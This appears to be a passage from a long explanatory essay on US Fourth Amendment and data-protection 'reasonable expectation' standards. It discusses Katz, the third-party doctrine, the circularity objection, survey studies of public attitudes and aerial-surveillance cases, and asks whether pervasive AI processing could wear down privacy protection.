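# Reasonable-expectation standards in privacy law and the spread of AI processing

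## What a reasonable-expectation standard is and how it could weaken

Privacy law often protects people only against uses of their information that they do not reasonably expect. The best-known example is the reasonable expectation of privacy test in US law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and courts treat official conduct as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Physically intruding on private property to obtain information also counts as a search, whatever anyone expects. If police conduct is neither a search nor a seizure, the amendment does not require a warrant. European and Californian data protection rules also refer to people's reasonable expectations when a company wants to reuse personal data. These are all expectation-based standards, meaning legal rules whose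 protection depends on what people expect, or may reasonably expect, to happen to their information.

A reasonable-expectation standard isn't tied to a particular technology, so judges can apply it to devices invented after courts created it. That openness may also be a weakness, because the standard could protect people less if they come to expect more intrusion, even if its wording stays the same. This gradual weakening is called drift. One possible cause is normalization, in which repeated exposure makes a practice seem ordinary.

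The question has become more pressing with pervasive AI processing, meaning the routine collection, analysis or reuse of personal information by AI systems in everyday products, workplaces and public places. A person may encounter such processing several times in a day and think little of it. Someone asks a chatbot about a debt, and the company stores the conversation. An AI assistant joins a work call and produces a transcript and a summary of who promised what. A roadside camera photographs a car, and police can later search the images by description. One camera company offers "white F-150 with a ladder in the back" as a sample search phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

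### The test from Katz v. United States

The American test comes from the Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of telephoning betting information across state lines, a federal crime, and attached an electronic recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth he used. Prosecutors introduced six recordings and won a conviction. A court of appeals upheld it because the agents had never physically entered the booth. *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) and *Goldman v. United States* (1942) had held that listening in without a trespass was not a search.

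The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, rejected the two sides' focus on whether a telephone booth was a "constitutionally protected area", because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". What people knowingly let outsiders see or hear gets no protection, even at home, but what they try to keep private may be protected even in a place open to the public. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see Katz inside. Stewart replied that Katz had sought to exclude "the uninvited ear" and did not need to keep himself out of sight. The agents had shown restraint, and a magistrate could have authorized everything they did, but they had not asked for a judge's approval beforehand, and their own restraint could not replace it.

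Stewart also reasoned that a narrower reading of the Constitution would overlook the "vital role" that public telephones had acquired in private conversation. The fact that telephones had become ordinary therefore counted in favour of protection. A technology's spread can strengthen an expectation of privacy as well as weaken it, depending on whether people come to rely on the technology or merely put up with it.

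Courts now use Justice John Marshall Harlan's wording. In a separate opinion agreeing with the majority, Harlan read the earlier cases as imposing two conditions. The person must have shown "an actual (subjective) expectation of privacy", and the expectation must be one that "society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'" Someone who leaves an object in plain view of outsiders fails the first condition, having shown no intention of keeping it private. People who talk in the open may hope that nobody hears them, but they fail the second because Harlan thought that hope unreasonable. A caller inside a telephone booth with the door shut meets both conditions, and Harlan called the booth a "temporarily private place" during that time.

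Nearly sixty years later, the Supreme Court majority in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case on phone location records, reaffirmed the test. The majority added that whether an expectation is legitimate depends more on "guideposts" from the amendment's history than on any fixed set of rules.

Justice Hugo Black alone dissented in *Katz*. The Fourth Amendment lists "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and Black took these words to mean tangible things that officers can search or seize, which a conversation is not. He argued that the framers knew about eavesdropping, which in their day meant listening under the eaves of a house, and could have forbidden it had they wished. He did not think judges should rewrite the amendment "to bring it into harmony with the times". His reading would be immune to drift, since the meaning of a list of objects does not change with public attitudes, but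 it would have left telephone calls with no constitutional protection against listening.

### What people do expect and what they should be able to expect

Harlan's second condition can be read empirically or normatively. On the empirical reading, a judge asks what people actually expect, which a survey could in principle answer. On the normative reading, a judge decides what people should be able to expect in a free society, whatever they have learned to tolerate. The opinions in *Katz* use both kinds of language without separating them. Harlan's "prepared to recognize" sounds like a fact about the public, while Stewart's "surely entitled to assume", said of the caller in the booth, sounds like a right.

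The empirical and normative readings may give the same answer for long periods, but they diverge when practice changes. Suppose most people now assume that companies keep and analyse every message they send. On the empirical reading, that assumption largely defeats the claim to privacy, while on the normative reading the judge still has to decide whether people should have to accept the practice.

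The empirical reading helps keep judges from mistaking their own attitudes for the nation's, but it ties protection to whatever the public has got used to. The normative reading can protect privacy even when people have got used to less of it, but it leaves open where the values come from, and the judges who supply them live in the same society and use the same phones as everyone else.

### The third-party doctrine

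How courts read the standard matters most when people pass information through companies. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. Justice Byron White had already expressed this idea in his concurrence in *Katz*, writing that a person who confides in another accepts the risk of betrayal and that the Fourth Amendment "does not protect against unreliable (or law-abiding) associates". In the 1970s the Court extended the idea from confidants to businesses.

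The first of the two leading cases is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in January 1973, officials found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a Georgia warehouse rented to Mitch Miller. Two weeks later, Treasury agents presented subpoenas to two banks for all of Miller's account records since October 1972. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents and, unlike a search warrant, does not need a judge's prior approval. Without telling Miller, the banks let the agents view microfilm and gave them copies of checks, deposit slips and statements. Miller argued that the banks had held this information for a limited purpose and that the subpoenas were defective.

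Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, did not address the defects in the subpoenas. He held that the documents were the banks' business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed. The checks were commercial instruments, and the other papers contained only information that Miller had voluntarily given to the banks and exposed to their employees. Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another", that the other person will pass the information to the government. He applied this even to a depositor who shares information on the understanding that the bank will use it for only one purpose.

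The Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Maryland* three years later, in 1979. A man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening phone calls to her. She described a car to police, who traced it to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register at its offices to record the numbers dialled from Smith's home, but not his conversations. It recorded a call to McDonough. Police used this and other evidence to get a warrant to search the house, where they found a phone book with the page turned down at her name. Smith received a six-year sentence.

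Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion applied Harlan's two conditions in turn. On the first, Blackmun reasoned that telephone users know they must give the number to the company to complete a call, and that they see their long-distance calls listed on the monthly bill. Most phone books also told them that the company could help trace "unwelcome and troublesome calls". He concluded that it was "too much to believe" that subscribers expected the numbers to stay secret. On the second, he reasoned that any such expectation would be unreasonable because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company and, like Miller, had assumed the risk of disclosure.

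Two of Blackmun's replies to Smith bear directly on automated processing. Smith conceded that a caller who gave the number to a human operator would have no claim, but argued that a machine was different. Blackmun regarded the switching equipment as the modern counterpart of the operator and saw no reason to reach another result because the company "has decided to automate". Smith also pointed out that telephone companies usually kept no record of local calls, such as the one to McDonough. Blackmun answered that the company had the facilities to record the number and was free to do so. He sensibly did not want constitutional protection to vary with a private corporation's billing practices. But a rule based on what a company could record weakens sooner than one based on what it does record, and the capacity to record has grown greatly since 1979.

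The dissenters attacked the doctrine at several points:

- **Choice.** Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Miller*, quoted a unanimous decision of the California Supreme Court, *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), whose author found it impossible to take part in modern economic life without a bank account. Justice Thurgood Marshall made the same objection in *Smith*. To speak of "assuming" a risk makes little sense where people have no realistic alternative.
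- **Purpose.** Marshall denied that privacy is something a person possesses "absolutely or not at all". Telling a phone company something for billing is not the same as telling the police.
- **Scope.** Stewart, the author of *Katz*, observed that the telephone company's equipment also carries the conversation itself and may record it. If exposure to the company defeats the claim to the numbers, it is hard to see why the words should survive.

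*Burrows* also shows how judges can disagree about what people expect. The California judges considered almost the same constitutional wording and the same kind of records. They found that customers reasonably expect privacy, based on testimony from bank representatives that they treated customer accounts as confidential. Powell and Blackmun drew their opposite conclusions from how banks and telephone companies operate. None of these judges had a survey, and Marshall remarked drily on the majority's "apparently exhaustive knowledge of this Nation's telephone books".

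Under the third-party doctrine, people may lose protection for their finances, letters and worries as more of this information passes through company servers, even if they care about its privacy as much as ever. The Congressional Research Service noted that a broad version of the doctrine could place a vast amount of digital information outside the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court has refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records, but how far that refusal extends is still unsettled.

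### The circularity objection

The circularity objection is that the law depends on people's expectations, which depend in turn on the law or on government practice.

A reasonable-expectation standard can be circular within legal doctrine itself. If reasonable people expect the privacy that courts have granted them, a court that consults their expectations is consulting past court decisions. Justice William Rehnquist addressed this problem in *Rakas v. Illinois*, a 1978 Supreme Court case in which passengers tried to challenge a police search of a car they did not own. In footnote 12, he conceded that it would be "merely tautological" to derive legitimate expectations from cases about when courts must exclude evidence. He wrote that legitimacy needed "a source outside of the Fourth Amendment", either concepts from property law or "understandings that are recognized and permitted by society".

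Social understandings solve the problem only if they are independent of what the government does. The second form of the objection is that they are not, because official practice shapes public attitudes, which in turn shape the law. Blackmun addressed this within a year, in footnote 5 of *Smith*. If the government announced on nationwide television that all homes were now open to warrantless entry, he wrote, people might in fact stop expecting privacy at home. Similarly, a refugee from a totalitarian country might wrongly assume that the police were listening to all his telephone calls. Blackmun concluded that the missing expectation should not count in either case, because influences "alien to well-recognized Fourth Amendment freedoms" had conditioned people's expectations. A "normative inquiry" would then be proper.

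The majority in *Smith* therefore reserved the normative reading for exceptional circumstances. Marshall complained that the Supreme Court had made no real effort to explain which circumstances would call for it, or why Smith's did not. He also pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, officials could announce that they would monitor random samples of first-class mail or private telephone conversations, and everyone who then posted a letter would have accepted the risk. Marshall thought the right question was which risks a person "should be forced to assume in a free and open society". He could cite Harlan, who had written the two conditions and later said in his dissent in *United States v. White* (1971) that the task of the law is "to form and project, as well as mirror and reflect".

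A much milder version of the television announcement had already figured in *Miller*. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' transactions for use in criminal and tax investigations. Some banks had not kept permanent records before, and the practice of keeping them had been declining. Powell nevertheless cited the statute as a sign that Congress had assumed depositors had no legitimate expectation of privacy in such records. The government's own order to keep the records thus became evidence that nobody could object to their use. The Supreme Court saw the requirement as an aid to an established police technique, not a "novel means designed to circumvent" the Fourth Amendment.

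Footnote 5 of Smith v. Maryland protects against a sudden, official assault on a settled freedom, but it fits gradual commercial change less well. When a company adds AI transcription to its meeting software, customers may welcome the feature, and its influence is not plainly "alien" to Fourth Amendment freedoms. Yet enough such features could alter expectations as thoroughly as a sudden government announcement would, and judges may never see an obvious emergency that prompts them to intervene.

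### How small steps could add up

A little arithmetic makes the worry more exact. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Put the intrusiveness of a practice on a scale, and let the level that people now accept be 0. A legal standard lets each new practice exceed the accepted level by at most *m*. After the practice has spread, people adjust, and the accepted level rises by some share *a* of the excess. If every new practice goes right up to the limit, each step adds *a* × *m*, and after *n* steps the accepted level has risen by

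*a* × *m* × *n*.

If *m* = 10 and *n* = 10, the most intrusive practice that the standard permits at the tenth step is 10 above the level reached after nine steps.

| Share of the excess that people absorb (*a*) | Rise in the accepted level after ten steps | Most intrusive practice permitted at step ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The wording of the standard, "no more than 10 above what people accept", is the same in every row. A fixed baseline measures each practice against the original 0, so it never allows more than 10, even if public attitudes change.

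The speed of change matters as well as its direction. A practice at 50 fails the standard if proposed at the outset. If it is approached in steps, the standard permits it at the fifth step with *a* = 1, at the twenty-first with *a* = 0.2, and never with *a* = 0. The television announcement in footnote 5 resembles the single jump to 50, which judges would notice and reject. A series of modest product updates could reach the same point without any one step standing out.

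The model is simplified. Few practices go to the legal limit, and *a* need not be constant. People may quickly get used to workplace transcription but never to cameras in a bedroom. *a* could even be negative if exposure provokes a backlash that leaves people accepting less than before. Courts also do not follow public attitudes step by step. On the normative reading, the standard depends on how far judges' own sense of what is acceptable shifts, which may happen more slowly or go unnoticed.

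Still, the dispute over drift depends largely on *a*, how strongly people's expectations respond to new practices. If they barely respond, an expectation-based standard is about as stable as a fixed one, and the circularity objection is a point of logic with little practical effect. If they respond strongly, the standard weakens in the conditions where people most need it. Blackmun wrote that subjective expectations "cannot be scientifically gauged", but researchers have since tried to gauge them by surveying people before and after changes in law and technology.

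## Do people's expectations fall as surveillance spreads?

Many lawyers and scholars assume that people come to expect less privacy over the years as surveillance spreads. The assumption is plausible, but until recently few researchers had checked it against data. Recent surveys support some parts of the argument much better than others.

### Small intrusions and a moving threshold

*Privacy Nicks*, by the law professor Hartzog, the philosopher Selinger and the computer science doctoral student Gunawan, sets out the argument in full. They think that American privacy law reacts only to large intrusions and lets small ones, which they call nicks, accumulate. A nick is a use of technology that makes more information about people known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm, such as a grocery shop identifying its customers by facial recognition. A chop creates a "significant, immediate,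 and unreasonable" risk, as when a stalker identifies a stranger with a face-search website. By this definition, using an AI assistant to transcribe a work call would usually be a nick.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that the law neglects "nicks", or small intrusions on privacy, for three reasons. Courts and regulators usually act only when someone can show harm, and a single nick does little harm. The law also excuses conduct that people have consented to or exposed themselves to, and it finds consent most readily when the intrusion is small. Finally, judges tend to examine one search or disclosure at a time, so they rarely weigh the combined effect of many.

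Once people are used to being watched, a company or police force that attempts something much more intrusive meets less resistance than it would have at the start. The new practice then becomes the baseline for further intrusions. Hartzog and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary primary school that begins with fitness trackers in gym class. Teachers then monitor pupils' brain activity, at first only to see whether they are paying attention. After test scores improve, the school adds full brain scans and feeds them to a machine-learning system that tailors lessons to each child. To parents who would have refused the scans at the outset, they now look like a modest extension of a familiar programme. Schools in the United States and China have already tested a headband that its maker says can detect concentration.

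Some of what people lose in this way was never a legal right. Strangers could not usually identify a passer-by, because nobody can remember enough faces. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such practical barriers structural constraints. Hartzog and colleagues build on Surden's point that lawmakers overlook them because no statute ever had to mention them. Facial recognition removes the barrier without any change in the law, so a judge who looks only at legal rules does not see that people have lost privacy.

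The psychological part of the argument contains several claims. One is habituation, in which people encounter cameras and sensors so often that they stop thinking about them. Another is that exposure makes people approve of surveillance. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more just because they have encountered them before, and that how common a practice is affects whether people consider it normal. People may also rationalize. Someone who keeps using Facebook despite misgivings can ease the discomfort by deciding that privacy is overrated or already dead. The last claim is resignation, in which people still dislike a practice but give up hope of avoiding it.

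Most of this psychology comes from research on other subjects, and Hartzog and colleagues admit that questions remain about whether exposure makes people favour surveillance. They don't want lawmakers to wait for the ideal studies, which would follow people for years, because normalization may have gone too far by the time the results arrive. This argument underlies their preference for bans and design rules over expectation-based standards. It is a reasonable case for precaution, but it doesn't show whether expectations fall or how fast.

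### Tests that depend on what people know

If protection depends on what people know, it can also shrink as they learn about surveillance, even if they don't come to accept it. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the majority inferred from phone bills and directories that subscribers knew the telephone company could record the numbers they dialled. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson has criticized this reliance on knowledge.

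This has some perverse consequences. A newspaper that reveals a secret police practice would weaken the next defendant's objection to it. A company that clearly tells its customers that AI will analyse their messages would leave them with weaker constitutional protection than a company that kept quiet. People who understood their devices least would have the strongest claims, unless a court assumed that everyone had the same average knowledge. Public awareness of what a technology can do usually keeps growing, even if approval of it falls after a scandal.

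Judges can add to the problem even when they pay no attention to public opinion. Tokson and another legal scholar, Ari Waldman, argue that courts often prefer to wait until social norms about a new technology settle before regulating it. Hartzog and colleagues, discussing this work, explain that norms do not settle permanently and that the delay gives surveillance time to spread. When a case does reach a court, judges may compare the new device with an older one they already allow, and so consider only the small difference between the two rather than the new practice's whole effect on privacy.

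### Resignation is different from acceptance

Someone who says "I expect the police to read my messages" may be making a prediction and still think the police have no right to read them. Hartzog and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Robert McArthur about Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, who keeps a diary although he knows the authorities will very probably find it. Winston cannot realistically predict that the diary will stay private, but McArthur thinks it is still reasonable for him to want privacy, and that he should be able to have it.

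People who predict less privacy may only have lost hope of controlling it. An employee may assume that the company's AI system stores every call and object to this, but keep using the system because the job requires it. If asked only what will happen to the recordings, this employee would give the same answer as a colleague who does not mind. Under the empirical reading of the reasonable expectation of privacy test, such resignation alone can weaken protection. Under the normative reading, protection is at risk mainly if people also come to believe they are owed less privacy.

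A good survey would therefore ask separately what people think will happen, what they think the law requires, and how much they object. No study has asked all three over a long period, but two projects have each asked some of them.

### Four surveys around Riley v. California

Kugler and Strahilevitz's *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017) reported the first direct test of whether the public's expectations follow the law. It distinguished two versions of the circularity objection. In the strong version, a well-publicized court ruling or government action changes expectations quickly, as people hear about it from the news and each other. In the weak version, the change takes a long time, perhaps decades, as new rules filter through police behaviour and popular culture.

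They built the study around *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held on 25 June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling suited a test of the strong version unusually well because it was unanimous, clear and surprising. NBC and CBS led their evening news with it, and most of the largest newspapers put it on the front page. It was therefore as likely as any Fourth Amendment decision to change what ordinary Americans expect.

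Because the Court had heard the case late in its term, Kugler and Strahilevitz could guess when the ruling would come. A survey firm recruited separate samples of adult citizens two weeks before the ruling, a week after it, and about one and two years later. Each sample matched the census on sex, age, race and ethnicity. Participants imagined that police had arrested someone, either for possessing cocaine or for attempted murder, and considered sixteen searches. Eight were physical, such as opening packages in the person's car, and eight involved the person's phone, such as reading the list of recent calls or opening the Facebook app.

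For each search, the participants said whether the arrested person would reasonably expect the police to do it, and whether the Constitution required a warrant. The first answer is closer to a prediction, and the second is closer to a judgment about what people are entitled to. The researchers scored the answers so that a higher number always meant more privacy, then averaged them. They also asked whether other police practices would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, again on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages, adjusted for small differences between the samples.

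| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Phone searches: privacy expected (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches: share thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches: privacy expected (1 to 5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Police switch on a laptop's webcam remotely (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
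| Police use facial recognition at a sporting event (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Police get emails from an internet provider (1 to 5) | – | 3.26 | 2.96 | 3.07 |

People expected slightly more privacy in their phones just after the *Riley* ruling. The average rose by 0.21, about a twentieth of the scale's range. The rise came entirely from the 40 percent of the second sample who said they had heard of the decision, who averaged 3.19. Those who had not heard of it averaged 2.88, which was not significantly different from the earlier sample. Opinions about physical searches did not change significantly. A year later the rise had disappeared, and only 21 percent remembered hearing of *Riley*. Those who remembered expected no more privacy than anyone else.

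Before the ruling, participants had not absorbed the existing rule. The law in most places let police look through an arrested person's phone, but participants already thought that about two-thirds of the phone searches needed a warrant. Kugler and Strahilevitz note that a surprising ruling in favour of the police would have been a harder test, since it would have contradicted what people already believed.

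At the end of the later surveys, the researchers told everyone what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among those who had not known about *Riley*, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the increase that news of the decision had produced. People often repeat back what a survey has just told them, and Kugler and Strahilevitz warned against treating such answers as evidence that opinion had really changed. Their warning applies to any experiment that gives people new information and immediately asks their opinion.

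### Why the slow version remains open

The study is strong evidence against rapid feedback between court rulings and public opinion. Kugler and Strahilevitz think it casts doubt on the weak version too, because the effect of *Riley* disappeared within two years instead of growing. But a two-year study cannot refute a theory about change over decades. Kugler and Strahilevitz concede that effects might appear after five, ten or twenty years, once people notice that the police behave differently, and that people might respond differently to a ruling that reduced their privacy.

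Kugler and Strahilevitz give three reasons for not worrying much that expectations will fall as surveillance spreads. Most people never see the police carry out searches, so they cannot get used to them. A slow shift would also probably require a ruling harsh and surprising enough for the public to notice, and the two expect such rulings to be rare. If expectations do change over a generation, Kugler and Strahilevitz think it is to the public's credit that its views keep up with reality. Circularity would trouble them only if opinions moved so fast that a judge could not sensibly ask what the public thinks.

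None of these reasons works well for pervasive AI processing. People see chatbots, meeting transcripts and cameras every day, so they can get used to them in a way they cannot get used to a search they never see. Companies can also introduce such products without any court ruling that might surprise the public. Kugler and Strahilevitz want to know whether survey results stay accurate long enough to be useful in court, and slow change is harmless for that purpose. Someone who fears a gradual loss of privacy can accept this and still object that courts relying on accurate surveys would write the loss into the law.

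Their table also contains some declines. Between the first and last surveys, the score for a remotely activated webcam fell by 0.28, more than the temporary rise after *Riley*, and the score for facial recognition at a sporting event fell by 0.20. The score for emails fell by 0.19 between the second survey, which was the first to include them, and the last. They treated these declines as evidence against circularity, since *Riley* should have pushed opinion the other way. That reasoning holds for the influence of courts, but Hartzog and colleagues would expect this kind of slow decline without any prompting from a court.

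Still, this is thin support for the erosion argument. The declines are statistically significant but very small, and the survey date explains less than one percent of the variation in people's answers. Scores for GPS tracking of cars, police access to phone location records and cameras in public parks did not fall significantly, though they should have if people were generally getting used to surveillance. Other events may have influenced the results, such as the 2016 dispute over unlocking an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Webcams, facial recognition and emails would be worth asking about again, since these surveys ended years before most people had used an AI chatbot.

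### The same questions thirty years later

A much longer comparison starts from a 1993 study by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, who asked people to rate how intrusive various police methods were. In 2023, 118 American adults rated fifteen of the same methods from 0 ("not at all intrusive") to 100 ("extremely intrusive"). Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) reported the results in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, a set of conference slides. They chose methods on which the case law had not changed materially between the two surveys. The table shows eight of the fifteen.

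| Police method | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search a person's bedroom | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| Inspect bank records | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Obtain a person's voiceprint | 48.2 | 70.8 |
| Watch someone's yard with binoculars | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Stop drivers at a roadblock to look at the occupants | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| Follow a pedestrian in a police car | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| Go through rubbish in opaque bags | 45.0 | 57.7 |
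| Question someone on a pavement for ten minutes | 69.5 | 46.4 |

Ratings rose for twelve of the fifteen methods, and the only significant fall was for questioning on the pavement. The 1993 and 2023 ratings had a correlation of 0.77, so people ranked the methods in much the same order both times. Bank records provide the clearest evidence on circularity. The Supreme Court removed their Fourth Amendment protection in *United States v. Miller* in 1976, yet people found police inspection of them more intrusive in 2023 than in 1993. If people learned what to expect from the law, even slowly, that rating should have fallen. Rubbish is a similar case, since the Court allowed police to search it without a warrant in 1988.

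The exception has at least two possible explanations. *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 ruling that let police briefly stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, may have changed attitudes over time. Or people may have grown used to the stops themselves, which had been covered heavily in the news. Jacobi and Jaeger say more research is needed to tell these apart. Visibility alone seems an incomplete explanation, because roadblocks and police cars are visible too, and people found both more intrusive than before.

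Who was in the sample matters more than its size. With 118 people, the likely sampling error for bank records is only about three points either way. But the researchers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose users are not a cross-section of Americans. If people in the new sample tended to choose higher numbers than those in 1993, most ratings would have risen without any change in opinion. Comparing rankings avoids this problem. Bank records moved only from fourth to third most intrusive of the fifteen methods, while questioning on the pavement dropped from fifth to fourteenth. The order of concern therefore looks stable apart from street questioning, where the change looks real, but the general rise in ratings is less certain.

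These figures come from the January 2024 slides. The published article, Jacobi and Jaeger's *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2025), also concludes that court decisions and government action have had little influence on the public's beliefs, with one important exception.

The participants also rated five newer methods, which they found more intrusive on average than the older ones. Smart glasses that check a person's identity by facial recognition scored 60.9, and a camera drone 400 yards above a back garden scored 80.6. Jacobi and Jaeger see a risk that protection could become too strong if judges follow the public's initial unease about a new device, because they may stop the police from using a tool that later becomes ordinary. Hartzog and colleagues would see the same unease as a defence that will wear off. The 2023 ratings aren't enough to show which view is right, but later researchers can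 use them as a baseline.

Questions about intrusiveness also don't measure resignation. People can be certain that the police will look at their bank records and still rate the practice close to 100 for intrusiveness. The 30-year comparison is therefore good evidence that people still mind surveillance, but it reveals little about whether they still expect privacy.

### What people think other people expect

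Jacobi and Jaeger also ran an experiment in which the same 118 participants read about eight cases where police obtained information stored by a novel technology. For each case, they first read what proportion of society believed that people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The proportion was given as 23, 51, 74 or 89 percent, or as a phrase such as "a significant minority" or "a supermajority". They then gave their own view on a scale from 0 to 100.

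People who read that a majority expected privacy were more likely to think an expectation of privacy existed. The size of the majority made no significant difference, so 51 percent had about as much influence as 89 percent. Describing the majority in words or as a number worked equally well.

*Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (Rader, 2023) reports a related experiment with 746 participants, in which social norms influenced people's choices about technologies that can infer things they may not want to disclose. Beliefs about what others do and beliefs about what others think both had an effect. Pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it, could make surveillance seem normal before anyone changes their mind about privacy. Colleagues who all dislike an AI transcription tool may each stay silent because nobody else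 has objected, and each may take the others' silence as agreement. In time, some of them may come to hold the view they wrongly attributed to the others.

Both experiments measured responses to information or beliefs at a single moment, and the surveys around *Riley* show that such effects can be much larger than those of real news. Jacobi and Jaeger's result probably overstates how far a published opinion poll would move the public. But it suggests a complication for courts, because a survey presented as neutral evidence of what people expect could influence those expectations. This matters most where opinion is evenly split, since a small error in the survey could make a minority look like a majority.

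A larger gap in all of this evidence is that almost every question concerned what the police may do. Pervasive AI processing directly affects a separate set of expectations, those about companies. Someone may be content for an AI company to analyse their conversations to improve its product but appalled if a detective reads them. A broad third-party doctrine treats their acceptance of the company's analysis as settling whether they can expect privacy from the police. For European and Californian rules on the reuse of data, the relevant expectations are those about the company. The finding that Americans still object to police searches of their bank records does not show whether they have grown used to banks, employers and AI companies analysing their data.

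### Whether judges consult the public at all

Surveys can stabilize the law only if courts use them. Levine and Chao (2026), in *The Empirical Double Standard*, compared published judicial opinions in several areas of American law where the legal test refers to what the community thinks. Judges regularly admit surveys in trademark and false advertising cases, for example to show whether customers would confuse two brands. They often admit flawed surveys too and let the jury decide how much weight to give them. In obscenity, death penalty and Fourth Amendment cases, judges mostly exclude surveys, ignore them, or reject them because of their defects.

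Levine and Chao found only one acknowledgment of such surveys in the Supreme Court's opinions on Fourth Amendment searches. It appears in Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone location records. Gorsuch wrote that judges are "hardly the representative group you'd expect (or want)" to make empirical judgments for hundreds of millions of people. He cited a 1993 survey to show that judges often misread public views, but did not propose that the Court rely on it.

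Levine and Chao considered whether differences between civil and criminal courts, including their rules on expert evidence and the stakes of their cases, could explain the contrast. They concluded that judges' intuitions were the more likely cause. Judges have strong moral instincts about crime and policing and feel able to decide without help, but they have few such instincts about whether shoppers will confuse two brands, so they accept help. The contrast itself is hard to dispute, but the explanation is inferred from what judges write, and the study could not cover unpublished decisions or cases that ended before trial.

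In *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*, Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood analysed briefs that cited empirical research in arguments about Fourth Amendment privacy, and how courts treated that research. Few courts had embraced it, and neither lawyers nor judges engaged much with the studies' methods. Judicial distrust of social science predates these surveys. Fradella had earlier examined 338 federal decisions that mentioned social science, and found that 56.1 percent expressed a negative view of the evidence and 41.5 percent a positive one.

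Judges have good reason to be cautious about surveys, because on the normative reading of the reasonable expectation of privacy test, a constitutional right should not depend on a poll, particularly if the public has been conditioned to expect little privacy. But a judge who ignores surveys avoids the effects of drift in public opinion only if judges' views are more stable than the public's, and showing that would require repeated surveys of judges.

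Judges' assumptions about social attitudes are sometimes right. Reason's *New Draft Article*, a post by the law professor Orin Kerr, summarizes three studies of about 600 people each that Kerr carried out with Kugler on curtilage, the area outside a home that the Fourth Amendment protects as part of it. The Supreme Court says that shared social attitudes largely determine both the limits of curtilage and which visitors may approach the door uninvited. The participants agreed closely with the courts about visitors, but most thought that the whole property was private, while courts protect only the area immediately around the house.

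Jacobi and Jaeger found no correlation between how intrusive their participants considered a method and how the Supreme Court had ruled on it. In 2023 people rated police inspection of their bank records at 86.4 for intrusiveness, less than a point below a search of their bedroom. Police generally need a warrant to search a bedroom, but under *Miller* the Fourth Amendment does not require one for bank records.

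## Technology in general public use: thermal imagers, aircraft and AI cameras

In some cases, the Supreme Court has considered how common a machine or activity had become when deciding whether anyone could reasonably expect privacy from it. Under such a rule, protection can change because a technology sells widely, even if surveys show no change in people's attitudes toward surveillance.

### Routine flight

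In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara received an anonymous tip that Dante Ciraolo was growing marijuana in his back garden. A six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner fence blocked the view from the ground. Officers without a warrant flew over the house in a private plane at 1,000 feet, recognized the plants by eye and photographed them. They used these observations to get a search warrant.

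Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a 5–4 majority, accepted that the garden was part of the home's curtilage and that Ciraolo wanted to keep it private. But he thought the expectation of privacy unreasonable because private and commercial flight "in the public airways is routine", and anyone flying over who glanced down could have seen the same plants. Justice Powell, the author of *Miller*, replied in dissent that airline passengers, unlike police flying over a particular garden to inspect it, get at most a fleeting and anonymous glimpse of the ground.

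On the same day, in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*, Burger allowed federal inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from the air. He added that a warrant might be necessary for sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellite technology. Satellite pictures of back gardens are now available to anyone with an internet connection.

*Florida v. Riley* (1989) concerned a greenhouse behind a mobile home in rural Florida. Two roof panels were missing, and a sheriff's officer circling in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through the gap. The Court again found no search, but without a majority opinion. Four justices stressed that any member of the public could legally have flown there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the test was whether the public flew at that height regularly enough, not whether it was legal to do so.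 She ruled against Riley because he had not shown that such flights were rare. The four dissenters also thought the frequency of flights mattered, so five justices agreed that privacy from aerial observation depended partly on how often the public flew at that height.

The one safeguard in O'Connor's approach is that police cannot make flight routine by flying more often themselves. *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), from the newsletter digest Crow's Nest, reports that Knoxville's police have begun sending drones from 12 docking stations to emergency calls. Those flights would not count toward making flight routine, but flights by hobbyists and delivery companies would.

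### The thermal imager in Kyllo v. United States

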